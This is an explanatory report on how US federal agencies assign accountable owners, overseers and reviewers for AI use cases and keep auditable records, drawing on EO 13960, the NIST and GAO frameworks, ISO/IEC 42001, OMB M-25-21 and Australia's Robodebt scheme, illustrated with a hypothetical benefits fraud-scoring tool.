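# Human oversight roles, documentation and auditability for government AI projects

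## What does it mean to put a named person in charge of a government AI system?

Governments increasingly use artificial intelligence. US agencies use it to match travellers' faces at airports, analyse veterans' benefit claims and help write disaster plans, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. Such systems make mistakes, and people can lose income or rights as a result. Many governments therefore require named people to answer for each system, and the agency to keep a file on it from proposal to retirement. The file should let someone outside the project verify how the agency built, approved and used the system, a property known as auditability.

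Suppose a benefits agency handles 40,000 claims a month, of which 400 are fraudulent. It buys a tool that scores every claim and flags 2,000 for review. Of the flagged claims, 280 are fraudulent and 1,720 are honest.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 280 | 1,720 | 2,000 |
| Not flagged | 120 | 37,880 | 38,000 |
| Total | 400 | 39,600 | 40,000 |

The tool finds 70% of the fraud and flags only about 4% of honest claimants. But honest claimants outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so 86% of the claimants it flags are honest. The tool's designers cannot decide whether that trade-off is acceptable, so an official has to decide and be able to explain why.

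### The use case and its lifecycle

Governments assign this responsibility by AI use case, meaning one specific purpose for which an agency uses AI. Assigning it by software product would work poorly, because the vendor in the example may sell the same scoring model to a tax office and to a hospital, where its errors affect different people and different laws apply. Even inside the benefits agency, flagging claims for a caseworker to read is one use case, and automatically stopping payment on a high score would be another that needs its own approval. An agency's list of its use cases, whether internal or public, is called its inventory or register.

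The lifecycle of a use case runs from proposal through development or purchase, testing, deployment, monitoring and change to retirement. GAO uses four phases (design, development, deployment and continuous monitoring) and adds that they often repeat and need not run in order. For example, if fraudsters learn what a fraud-detection tool looks for, the agency may retrain the tool and must then test it again.

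An agency can refuse a system most cheaply at the proposal stage, before anyone has paid for it, but some systems skip that stage. GAO describes a chatbot that came to the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, as part of software for tracking building and equipment maintenance. The vendor had offered the chatbot as an extra that no stated requirement called for. A use case that arrives this way has no proposal, and it has no owner unless somebody notices it.

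### Owner, operator, overseer, reviewer

The accountable owner is the named official who answers for one use case. In the example, this might be the director of the claims programme. The owner decides whether the agency should flag claims this way and makes sure that the law permits it. The owner also signs the risk acceptance, a decision that the remaining risks are tolerable, which here include 1,720 wrongly flagged people a month. The owner needs authority over the budget and staff and the power to switch the system off, which a junior analyst doesn't gain by having "owner" in the job title. The role doesn't require programming skill.

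Operators use the system's output in their daily work. They are the caseworkers who open the 2,000 flagged claims, and each of them answers for handling those claims properly. They cannot answer for the tool as a whole because they see only part of what it does. They do not see the 120 fraudulent claims it missed, which are among the 38,000 that went through without further review.

An overseer is a person assigned to watch the system as a whole while it is in use, with the power to question, override or stop it. The overseer would notice patterns that don't show in a single claim, such as the number of flagged claims rising from 2,000 to 5,000 in a month, or flags piling up in one district.

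Before the owner decides, an independent reviewer who did not build the system examines its impact assessment. The agency writes this assessment before deployment to analyze the system's purpose, data, likely effects and safeguards. The reviewer might ask why the agency tested the tool on claims from only two offices. The owner still makes the decision, but the reviewer's question stays on record.

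In a small agency, one person can be both the owner and the overseer of an AI system, but it makes little sense for the person who built the system to review it. An easier mistake is to name the caseworkers as the tool's overseers when they have only been asked to check claims.

### Approving, watching and answering

Discussions of oversight often distinguish between a human "in the loop", who approves each decision before it takes effect, and a human "on the loop", who monitors the system as it acts and intervenes when something looks wrong. Neither term specifies who is accountable for the system as a whole, and that person may never review an individual decision.

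The difference matters for staffing. If a caseworker needs 15 minutes for a claim, checking the 2,000 flags takes 500 hours a month, the work of three or four people. Checking all 40,000 claims would take 10,000 hours and more than sixty people. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that the department no longer had the staff or contract support to keep a human in the loop. Rojas wanted tools that do the work and then report back, and would give them minimal privileges and monitor them continuously, which would move people from in the loop to on it. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, disagreed, saying that people who use AI are "still responsible for the consequences", as they would be if they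 gave a gun to a child.

Conference remarks by an IT security lead are weak evidence about benefit decisions. Even if Rojas is right about staffing, the argument counts only against having a person approve every decision, because one accountable owner needs about the same staffing whether the tool handles 400 claims or 40,000.

Some systems cannot wait for a person's approval. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the White House Office of Management and Budget's current memorandum on federal AI use, gives the example of a safety mechanism that must act at once to prevent harm. The agency must still work out who oversees such a system and who is accountable for it. Having a person in the loop also does not guarantee a real check, because people tend to accept a machine's output without examining it enough (automation bias).

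### Why government differs from business

The pressure on a government agency to find and correct errors has to come from somewhere other than the market. An online shop that wrongly blocks an honest customer loses the sale to a rival and may notice the lost revenue. When an agency wrongly stops a claimant's benefit, the claimant has no rival welfare office to go to, and the mistake may even make the agency's budget look better.

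Much of the named person's responsibility comes from law. Under the US Administrative Procedure Act, an agency that denies a written application must generally give a brief statement of its grounds. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that welfare recipients are entitled to a hearing before their payments end. The Federal Records Act requires agencies to keep records of their decisions and essential transactions. A high score from a fraud tool satisfies none of these duties by itself, because the claimant can't learn from it what went wrong and an appeal body has no reasoning or evidence to examine. An official has to be able to state which facts counted against the claim and produce the record.

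A public agency also needs legal authority for what it does, whereas a business may generally do anything the law does not forbid. An agency therefore has to establish that the law permits an AI system before it considers how accurate the system is. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, nobody took charge of the legal question.

### Robodebt

Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019. It compared tax office data with the incomes that social security recipients had reported, to identify people who had been overpaid. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax data typically gave only a total for the year. The scheme therefore spread that total evenly across the fortnights, a method called income averaging.

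Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, A$26,000 in total, then lost the job and truthfully reported no income while on benefits for the second half. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 across all 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. The person's thirteen reports of no income then appear false, and the person receives a debt notice.

Robodebt was simple automation, not machine learning. It applied written rules involving a division and a comparison, and anyone could have checked the arithmetic by hand. It also had no basis in law. Its results were inaccurate, and its method broke the Social Security Act's rules for calculating a person's income, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), the Australian banking regulator's summary of the subsequent inquiry.

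Figures for the scheme's size differ, partly because they count different things. Mortgage Business, a trade publication, put the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, against more than 400,000 people. The government collected less than it demanded. The New Daily (2023) put the amount collected at more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each. The government that later set up the inquiry counted more than 500,000 victims (Prime Minister of Australia, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019. In 2020 the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement with the victims and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. Scott Morrison, then prime minister, apologised that June.

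Commissioner Catherine Holmes delivered the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme on 7 July 2023, with 57 recommendations. She called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and found it remarkable "how little interest there seems to have been" in whether it was lawful. One department made the payments and another administered the social security law, so each could regard legality as the other's responsibility.

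The commission heard that officials had ignored advice and serious questions about the scheme's legality, as The New Daily reported, and public criticism was already heavy by the end of 2016. Several watchdogs made inquiries, and the legal blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) notes that the commission later criticised two of them, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office and the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner. Tribunal members also struck down the use of averaging in numerous individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The scheme continued despite these warnings and rulings. An agency can lose an appeal, cancel that one debt and keep sending notices to everyone else, so an accountable owner is needed to apply the ruling to the system that produced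 the debt.

Robodebt's problems went beyond a missing name on a form. Ministers and heads of department held office throughout, and JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) describes a sealed chapter of the commission's report that recommends referring individuals for prosecution. Officials who ignored legal advice might also have signed a risk acceptance. Still, a signed acceptance with the legal advice attached would have recorded who decided and on what basis. The commission needed 46 days of hearings and 115 witnesses to reconstruct that, along with much else.

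Robodebt also shows a weakness in rules that apply only to AI. OMB's definition of AI excludes systems that run only on human-defined rules, so a similar US system would fall outside the memorandum's safeguards.

### Executive Order 13960

In the United States, the requirement to assign roles and keep records for government AI dates back to Executive Order 13960, which President Trump issued in December 2020. The order sets nine principles for civilian agencies that design, develop, buy or use AI. Under the sixth, "Responsible and traceable", people's roles in these activities must be "clearly defined, understood, and appropriately assigned" (Federal Register, 2020). The activities, and the relevant inputs and outputs of particular applications, must also be "well documented and traceable, as appropriate and to the extent practicable."

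The order says agencies "shall" assign the roles, with no exception for difficulty, but only that they "should" document them, as far as is practicable. Other principles add a way to switch off applications that depart from their intended use, and a duty to monitor, audit and document compliance with safeguards. The order also created the annual inventory of AI use cases. An agency that found an existing application in conflict with the order had 120 days to produce a plan to fix or retire it, which a responsible official had to approve. The order does not cover the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, national security systems, AI research, or AI inside common commercial products such as word processors.

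The order is still in force. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists it among the sources of current federal requirements and notes that President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 AI order. OMB requires agencies to keep their use of AI trustworthy, secure and accountable in accordance with the order, and the *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) cites the order as one basis for the inventory. Congress has since written the inventory into law, according to the news site FedScoop. A newer order, of 29 September 2026, tells agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI". Dickey's *AI by any other name* explains that the legal definition stays the same for now and existing documents don't need to be rewritten.

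Order 13960 gave each agency 30 days to specify one or more officials to coordinate the principles across the agency, but it did not require a named owner for every use case. Under OMB's current memorandum, risk is accepted for each use case individually. Order 13960 also creates no right enforceable against the government in court. If the benefits agency in the example were federal and had left its tool without an owner, none of the 1,720 honest claimants could sue under the order for that failure. Each would have to contest the decision on their own claim, as the Robodebt recipients did before their tribunals.

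## What do the NIST and GAO frameworks ask for?

Executive Order 13960 requires agencies to assign roles and document their work on AI, but it doesn't describe what good roles and records look like. Two US government frameworks do. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for any organisation that builds, buys or uses AI. GAO published its AI accountability framework in June 2021 for federal programme managers and the auditors who check their work.

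NIST's framework is voluntary. Congress asked for it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST wrote it to suit organisations of every size and sector. More than 240 organisations contributed over 18 months, according to NIST's overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*.

### NIST's four functions

NIST's framework divides AI risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies, roles, training and risk tolerance across the organisation, and supports the other three functions. In Map, an agency establishes what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. It should then know enough to decide whether to proceed. In Measure, it tests for the risks it has mapped, before deployment and regularly afterwards. In Manage, it decides whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each risk.

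Under Govern, the benefits agency with the fraud-scoring tool would decide who may approve such a tool. Under Map, it would identify that a false flag can delay an honest claimant's payment, and under Measure, it would arrive at the figure of 1,720 false flags a month. Under Manage, it would decide whether to accept that figure, raise the score that triggers a flag, or drop the tool. NIST expects most users to start with Map once governance is in place, but they can perform the functions in any order and should repeat them as the system changes.

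NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the functions into 72 subcategories, each a short description of a result to achieve. A companion Playbook suggests actions to take and questions to document. Fourteen of the subcategories bear most directly on roles and records. NIST doesn't specify what would prove that an agency has achieved any of them, so an outsider has to infer that from the wording.

### Roles, training and oversight

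Under Govern 2.1, an agency documents its roles, responsibilities and lines of communication for AI risk, and makes them clear to staff throughout the organisation. NIST's *Govern*, a chapter of the Playbook, lists twelve kinds of role to define, from boards to procurement staff, and recommends managing testing separately from development. It also suggests recording who is "ultimately responsible for the decisions of the AI" and whether that person knows the system's intended uses and limits. A chart naming the claims director as the fraud tool's owner would be partial evidence that the agency meets Govern 2.1. Because the roles must be clear to staff, an auditor would also need to ask some caseworkers whom they'd call if the tool went wrong, and compare their answers with the chart.

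Under Govern 2.3, executives take responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. NIST suggests that they declare how much risk they will tolerate and delegate the power and resources to manage it. The obvious evidence is a signed decision to deploy, but it also matters when they set the limit on risk. If the agency's leaders decided to tolerate flagging 5% of honest claimants only after learning that the tool flagged 4%, the limit didn't constrain their decision to deploy it.

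An agency meets Govern 3.2 by defining separate roles for the people who oversee AI systems and the people who work with them. NIST calls the division of a task between people and software a "human-AI configuration", which can range from fully manual to fully automatic. The Playbook recommends setting different proficiency standards for operating a system and for overseeing it. If the benefits agency describes both the caseworkers' and the overseer's jobs only as "reviews AI outputs", it hasn't separated the roles.

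Two NIST subcategories deal with competence. Govern 2.2 covers training in AI risk management for the agency's staff and partners. NIST suggests that staff formally acknowledge their roles and learn how to escalate a concern. Under Map 3.4, the agency also has to define, assess and document how proficient its operators are with the system. Attendance records might satisfy the training requirement, but they don't measure proficiency. To measure it, the agency could give each caseworker fifty old claims with known outcomes, some of them wrongly flagged, and record how many of the wrong flags the caseworker clears.

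NIST points out in the Map chapter of its Playbook that professionals who use AI will often not need to understand machine learning. Doctors, for example, bring medical knowledge, and the difficulty is using that knowledge without displacing it. NIST therefore suggests involving operators in testing under realistic conditions and certifying people to operate a system within a defined context.

Map 3.5 applies the same idea to oversight processes, which the agency defines, assesses and documents. NIST considers it of "vital importance" to evaluate oversight procedures before deployment in high-stakes settings, and it advises retesting them after major changes. A flow chart with a box marked "human review" shows only that the agency has defined a process. To assess the process, testers could give the overseer a month of figures containing a deliberate fault, such as a surge of flags in one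 district, and record how long the overseer takes to notice it and suspend the tool.

### Inventories, limits and risks

Govern 1.6 calls for an inventory of AI systems, with resources that match the organisation's risk priorities. NIST describes the inventory as a database that may hold each system's documentation, incident plans, links to source code and the names of the people involved. One person or team should be responsible for maintaining it. NIST prefers that it cover every system, or at least the high-risk ones, so that staff can quickly find out when someone last updated a model or how many people the agency's models affect.

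An auditor would do better to start from the agency's software contracts, check which AI features each product contains, and see whether the inventory lists them, because reading the inventory alone won't show what is missing. This might catch a case like the chatbot that came to the General Services Administration as part of maintenance software.

NIST also refers to AI systems rather than use cases, so an agency that uses the fraud tool for two purposes might list it only once in its inventory. It can avoid this by giving each use its own entry.

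Under Map 2.2, an agency documents the limits of what a system knows and how people may use and oversee its output. The fraud tool's file should state, for example, that 14% of the claims it flags are fraudulent and that its developers tested it on claims from two offices. NIST also suggests checking whether users understand the output. A caseworker may read a score of 90 as a 90% chance of fraud, so the file needs both a written explanation of the score and the results of a test of whether caseworkers understand it.

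Under Govern 4.2, teams should document the risks and potential impacts of their AI and communicate about them more broadly. NIST recommends starting impact assessments early and repeating them as the system and its goals change. It also suggests considering conflicts of interest in the team being assessed. Good evidence would be an assessment dated early enough to have informed the decision to launch, later versions that show what changed, and something that people outside the team have received.

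Measure 2.8 has weaker wording. An agency examines and documents the transparency and accountability risks it identified under the Map function, so an agency that identified none has nothing to examine. A substantial record would describe a specific problem, such as a vendor's refusal to disclose which facts raise a claimant's score, along with what the agency tried and what it still cannot explain to claimants. Under Govern 6.1, on third-party software, the Playbook includes a more specific question about whether the organisation has made the system auditable, for instance by tracing its development, recording where its training data came from and logging its processes and outcomes.

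Manage 1.4 covers residual risks, which remain after the agency has done what it can. NIST's *Manage* recommends marking each as accepted, transferred or only minimally reduced, and telling downstream organisations and people about it. The 1,720 false flags and the 120 missed frauds both belong in such a record. Read literally, however, the subcategory covers risks to "downstream acquirers" and "end users", and a claimant is neither. NIST deals with effects on individuals and communities in Map 5.1, so an agency that worked only from Manage 1.4 could leave out the people with most to lose. The subcategory also calls for documentation but not a signature, so it falls short of a risk acceptance by a named official.

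### Monitoring, switching off and retiring

Manage 4.1 covers monitoring after deployment, including user feedback, appeals and overrides, incident response and the handling of changes. NIST's suggestions include regular red-teaming, in which testers attack or stress a system to find its weaknesses, and sharing errors and near-misses with incident databases. A monitoring plan alone is not sufficient evidence, because Manage 4.1 calls for the plan to be implemented. The auditor would also want the monthly reports and at least one case in which a problem led to a change. Robodebt would have failed this test, because the government did not change the scheme when it lost appeals.

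Under Manage 2.4, an agency assigns responsibility for overriding or deactivating a system that behaves in ways inconsistent with its intended use. NIST says this may be needed when, for example, risks exceed the agreed tolerance or the agency cannot feasibly bring the system into line with the law. It advises setting thresholds for these decisions, keeping a backup so that work can continue, preserving material for legal review and investigating the root cause. For the fraud tool, the agency could write down that the overseer suspends scoring if monthly flags pass 3,000. The best evidence would be the record of a real suspension or a drill, including how long it took and how caseworkers selected claims in the meantime.

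Govern 1.7 covers retiring AI systems. Deleting a system can create risks because a regulator or court may need it later. NIST suggests deciding where to store retired systems and for how long, and keeping related material such as past predictions, explanations and passwords. For example, if an agency replaced a tool in 2027 and a claimant appeals in 2028 against a decision from 2026, the retirement procedure works if the agency can still load the 2026 version and show what it produced for that claim.

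### The revision of NIST's framework

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to revise the framework and remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change, according to a later notice in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). At the end of August 2026, NIST still described the revised version as in progress and planned to update the Playbook only after completing it.

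None of the fourteen subcategories mentions those topics itself, but Govern 3.2, on oversight roles, is in a category headed "Workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes". NIST would have to rewrite that heading or move the subcategory, and the number could change even if the substance stayed the same. An agency that cites "Govern 3.2" in a policy should therefore also record which version it means.

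Two NIST publications from November 2026 cover related topics but don't change the guidance on roles. They use the new term "SI", although Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that some agencies still write "AI". NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces the findings of a workshop held that May with more than 400 participants. It lists evidence collection as future work, along with clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users when something goes wrong, so NIST regards that question as unsettled. The other publication, a draft open for comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026), describes attacks against AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence, and defences against those attacks. It doesn't cover who should answer for an agent's actions.

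### GAO's framework and its audit procedures

GAO's framework groups 31 key practices under four principles. Governance covers goals, roles and legal compliance. Data covers the sources and quality of the data a system uses. Performance covers whether the system does its job, and includes a practice on human supervision. Monitoring covers whether the system stays reliable over time and whether the agency should keep or expand it.

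GAO drew these practices from a forum of experts, interviews and published literature. In a passage quoted by the news site MeriTalk, GAO says it looked for at least two sources that noted a practice's importance. That shows some expert agreement, but it is not evidence that agencies make fewer mistakes when they follow the practices.

GAO divides governance into an organisational level and a system level. At the organisational level, an agency sets goals, assigns roles, recruits staff and plans for risk. At the system level, it documents technical specifications, checks that the system complies with the law, and gives outsiders information on the system's design and limits. AFCEA, an association for communications and electronics professionals, says the organisational level is familiar to federal agencies and the system level is newer. The distinction matters because an agency can have an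 AI strategy, a board and a trained workforce without having checked whether a particular system, such as a fraud detection tool, is lawful.

What distinguishes GAO's framework from NIST's is that each practice comes with questions to consider and with procedures for an auditor to carry out. The article INTOSAI Journal's *GAO Publishes Groundbreaking Framework for AI Accountability*, written for government audit offices, stresses that non-experts can use it to ask the right questions. Practice 1.2, on roles and responsibilities, shows how this works. GAO starts with two questions:

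- What are the roles, responsibilities and delegated authorities of the people who design, develop, deploy, assess and monitor the system?
- How far has the agency clarified these to the people concerned?

The auditor then collects the organisation charts, board charters and policies meant to define the roles, and checks whether they do so and whether the structure allows timely corrections. Finally, the auditor interviews managers and others to find out whether people at all levels understand the roles and structure.

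At the benefits agency, the auditor might find a charter that puts an AI board in charge of "all AI tools" and a chart that puts the claims director in charge of fraud detection, so on paper both are responsible for the fraud detection tool. In interviews, the director says that only the board can switch the tool off, and the board's chair says that the board only gives advice. The auditor also learns that monthly flags jumped to 5,000 in March and that the tool ran unchanged until June. Together, this evidence supports a finding that nobody had working authority over the tool, which the charter and chart alone would not have shown.

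GAO also asks that contracts give enough access to a vendor's data, models and parameters for oversight and auditing. Agencies have to arrange this before they buy. An agency that signs without such a clause may be unable to answer an auditor's questions later, even if its internal roles are clear.

The two frameworks overlap by design. While NIST was still drafting, Mayo, a scientist at GAO, wrote to NIST to make sure it knew of GAO's work. The Playbook now cites GAO's framework throughout and repeats both questions on roles word for word. An agency that has prepared for GAO's audit of practice 1.2 has therefore done much of the work for NIST's Govern 2.1.

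### A standard with certificates

Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, an organisation can hire a certification body to audit its management of AI and receive a certificate if it passes. Neither US framework offers this. The standard requires top management to assign and communicate the responsibilities and authorities for relevant roles. It also requires the organisation to assess its systems' impacts, keep specified documents and run internal audits.

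| | NIST framework | GAO framework | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main users | Any organisation | Federal managers and auditors | Any organisation |
| Content | 72 outcomes | 31 practices, with questions and audit procedures | Requirements and 38 reference controls |
| Outside check | None built in | Government or third-party auditors | Certification body |
| Result | No formal result | Audit findings | Certificate |

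ISO/IEC 42001 is also stricter about omissions. An organisation must list the controls it applies and justify leaving out any of the 38, and an auditor can challenge those decisions. An organisation that uses NIST's framework can skip a subcategory without telling anyone.

A certificate is still limited evidence about a particular use case, because it covers the management system within boundaries the organisation sets. The benefits agency could certify its IT department but leave out the claims division, which uses the fraud tool. The standard also lets the organisation define and assign AI roles to suit its own needs, so certification doesn't guarantee that the fraud tool has one named owner.

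### Can an agency follow a framework and name nobody?

The main criticism of flexible frameworks is that an agency can claim to follow one without putting anybody in charge. Suppose the benefits agency adopts this policy: "The AI Governance Board oversees AI risk. Programme offices manage the risks of the tools they use. All staff complete annual training." The policy names no individual, but it documents roles, as NIST's Govern 2.1 requires, and separates oversight from use, under Govern 3.2. If executives sit on the board, the agency can also argue that its leaders have taken responsibility under Govern 2.3.

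The Playbook comes closer to requiring a name. It refers to "a specific team and individual" responsible for managing AI risk, and suggests putting people's names and contact details in the inventory. But one individual could hold that responsibility for the whole agency and know little about the fraud tool. NIST also invites organisations to use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like. Manage 2.4 is harder to satisfy with a vague policy, because staff have to understand who can deactivate the system, but an auditor would have to ask them to find out whether they do.

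GAO's framework is open to a similar objection. An agency could define roles for offices and boards without naming individuals, and GAO lets management decide how extensive the technical documentation should be. The interviews help auditors expose arrangements that exist only on paper, but auditors may not examine every system.

The argument for flexibility is that agencies differ too much for one template. NIST acknowledges that a small organisation may be unable to keep separate teams for development, risk management and audit. GAO ties the amount of documentation to a system's complexity and risk. Both points are reasonable. An office that uses AI to sort its own meeting notes doesn't need the fraud tool's appeal process or its tests on honest claimants, and requiring them would create a lot of pointless paperwork.

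However, this justifies flexibility about tests, reviewers and the length of the file. It doesn't show that any agency would be unable to record who owns a system. A small agency can name the same person as owner and overseer, and a large one can name a different owner for each use case. If staff change often, the entry can list the post as well as its current holder. This takes a line in the inventory and the effort of keeping it current, so the criticism is right that the name should be a fixed requirement even where the rest of the file varies.

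A more serious objection is that naming someone as the owner can harm them. NIST calls oversight "a shared responsibility", and under Govern 3.2 it cites Madeleine Clare Elish's article on "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures of systems over which they had little control. A junior analyst named as the fraud tool's owner would be in that position. The entry therefore needs to state the person's powers next to their name, and an auditor can test it by asking that person how to switch the system off.

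## Whom must a US federal agency name for each AI use?

NIST and GAO can recommend that an agency name people, but OMB can require it. OMB's April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, sets the current rules for federal AI use. Every agency must have a Chief AI Officer, the senior official responsible for AI across the agency. For each high-impact use case, an independent reviewer must examine the impact assessment, and an individual must then sign to accept the risk. Other use cases need no signature, and OMB doesn't require agencies to name anyone to monitor a system after launch.

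The memorandum binds independent regulators as well as the agencies that Executive Order 13960 covers. OMB's list of memoranda showed no amendment or replacement up to 24 June 2026, and the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) still relies on the memorandum in its AI policy dated 26 August. A later OMB memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), adds rules for language models and refers to M-25-21's requirements.

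### Which uses are high-impact?

OMB treats AI as high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for decisions or actions that have a legal, material, binding or otherwise significant effect on any of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
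- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including high-value property and classified information

OMB also lists fifteen categories that it presumes to be high-impact. Several concern physical safety, such as traffic control, robots that could injure people, and hazardous chemicals. One covers medical diagnosis and treatment. Others cover policing, border control and sanctions, including facial recognition, crime forecasts and risk assessments of foreign visitors. The list includes limits on protected speech, translation that directly informs an agency decision, and decisions on federal hiring, pay and dismissal. The benefits agency's fraud tool falls under a category for government services, which includes fraud detection and decisions on continued eligibility.

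An agency can rebut the presumption if an "appropriate agency official" decides that the use case doesn't meet the definition and notifies the Chief AI Officer in writing. The agency must publish a summary of this decision, which the Chief AI Officer can reverse at any time.

OMB allows a high-impact finding with or without human oversight, so the benefits agency's tool could be high-impact even if a caseworker reads every flagged claim. The finding depends on how much the decision rests on the score. If the agency holds a payment as soon as the tool flags the claim, the flag is the main basis for the delay, whatever the caseworker concludes later. The agency has a better argument against a high-impact finding if payments continue during the review and caseworkers must find their own evidence before stopping one.

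OMB's wording weakens the presumption because one passage applies it only to AI that already serves as a principal basis for a decision. An agency could dispute that its AI does so, then claim that the presumption never arose and that it owed the Chief AI Officer no written notice. Another passage requires notice for use cases "in these categories", so filing notice is safer.

Agencies reach these decisions in different ways. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* reports that the Energy Department has a working group with a checklist, while the Transportation Department has a committee that advises its AI chief on effects on rights and safety. The definition is also open to dispute. The Office of Personnel Management thinks AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside it, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for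 more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

### The chain of responsibility

| | Who can hold the role | Decides or signs | Power to stop a system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief AI Officer | A senior executive at large agencies, grade 14 or above elsewhere | Waivers and pilots; can overrule a finding that a use is not high-impact | Indirect, for example by revoking a waiver |
| AI governance board (large agencies) | Chair at Deputy Secretary level, with the Chief AI Officer as vice-chair | Coordinates AI policy across the agency | None stated |
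| Official who accepts the risk | A trained official at the "lowest appropriate level" | Signs the risk acceptance | Can refuse to sign; none stated after launch |
| Independent reviewer | Someone in the agency who wasn't involved in development | Comments on the impact assessment | None |
| Operators | Staff trained on the specific system | Act on its output case by case | None stated |

The Chief AI Officer keeps the inventory, sets up the process for identifying high-impact uses, arranges for independent review and oversees compliance. OMB lets an agency give the post to an existing official, such as its chief information officer, if that person has significant expertise in AI. The Departments of Homeland Security and of Housing and Urban Development did so, according to their 2025 compliance plans, which FedScoop reviewed. This puts AI under someone who already controls systems and budgets,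 but the official responsible for delivering new technology may then also decide when to waive a safeguard for it.

The governance board includes people responsible for law, privacy, civil rights, budgets and cybersecurity. An agency can use an existing body as its board. The board is useful for settling disputes between offices, but OMB doesn't require it to approve individual systems.

Officials at the "lowest appropriate level" make that decision, but OMB doesn't define the phrase. It encourages agencies to choose someone accountable for the "mission outcome" of the use case. At the benefits agency, this suggests the claims director, who is the tool's accountable owner. The director knows how a delayed payment affects a claimant, which an official in central IT may not. But the director is also responsible for how much fraud the programme catches, which is a reason to accept a risk that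 falls on honest claimants.

### The fraud tool from determination to shutdown

If the agency treats the tool as high-impact, it first has to test it in a way that reflects the results it expects in real use, and prepare a plan to reduce the risks. If the vendor won't disclose its code or model, OMB allows the agency to query the tool and study its answers, or to send the vendor test data and receive the results. For example, the agency could send 5,000 old claims and compare the vendor's scores with what investigators found. It should withhold those findings from the vendor, because a model that has learned the answers will look more accurate than it is.

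The agency then writes the impact assessment, and an independent reviewer looks for concerns and gaps. The agency must add any comment, such as one that the test claims came from only two offices, to the file and send it to the person who will accept the risk.

OMB's test of independence is loose because it excludes only people involved in the system's development. A vendor developed this tool, so almost everyone at the agency passes. Read literally, the rule would even let the manager who chose the vendor, or an analyst who reports to the claims director, review the assessment. An agency that wants an independent review has to choose someone who has no stake in the purchase and doesn't report to the claims director.

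The claims director reads the comments and decides whether to accept the risk. The reviewer can't veto the tool, and OMB doesn't require the director to answer the comments. But if the director signs, the file shows that the director had the warning about the two offices and accepted the risk anyway. Federal information systems also need a security approval, but an agency can't use it as its risk acceptance, because a system can be well protected against hackers and still flag too many honest people.

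Once the tool is in use, the agency must monitor it for harmful effects and for changes in the system, its data or its setting. Caseworkers must receive periodic training specific to the tool. Where practicable, the tool also needs a fail-safe that limits serious harm, for example by continuing a payment when the software fails.

OMB requires the impact assessment to include procedures for reassessing the tool after a significant modification, meaning a change that makes earlier tests, training or documents misleading. Examples could include retraining the model or using the same scores for a new purpose, such as stopping payments automatically.

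A claimant who loses money must, "when appropriate", have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal. The agency can use its existing benefits appeal for this, but, as in Robodebt, correcting one claim leaves the fault in the system.

If the tool doesn't comply with the required practices, the agency must safely discontinue it. The agency must also have a plan to suspend high-impact AI that performs poorly, and must stop using AI whose risks it cannot properly reduce. OMB assigns these duties to the agency and doesn't specify which official orders the shutdown. Agencies had until April 2026 to document that their existing high-impact systems met the requirements.

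### Pilots and waivers

An agency can run a pilot without following these practices in full, but it must still apply them where practicable. OMB requires the pilot to be limited in scale and duration, and the Chief AI Officer must certify it and track the certification centrally. People who may interact with the AI should be able to opt in or out when possible, with enough notice to make an informed choice.

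OMB sets no maximum size or length for a pilot. If the benefits agency tried its tool on a tenth of its claims, the tool would flag 172 honest claimants a month, or 1,032 over six months. These claimants can lose money just as they would after a full launch, though a pilot is a reasonable way to learn how a tool performs. Asking claimants for consent would hardly work, because those committing fraud would opt out. The Chief AI Officer would do well to include an end date and a cap on the number of claims in the certification.

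A waiver excuses a high-impact use case from one or more of the required practices. Only the Chief AI Officer can grant one, in coordination with other officials, and cannot delegate the power. The officer must assess the risks of the specific system in its specific setting and find in writing that the practice would do one of two things:

- increase risks to safety or rights overall
- create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations

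After a hurricane, for example, an agency might want AI to sort applications for emergency housing. If full testing would take six weeks and leave families without shelter, the Chief AI Officer could argue that the delay is more dangerous than the tool. If the officer waived the test, the agency would still need a signed risk acceptance and a human review of refusals.

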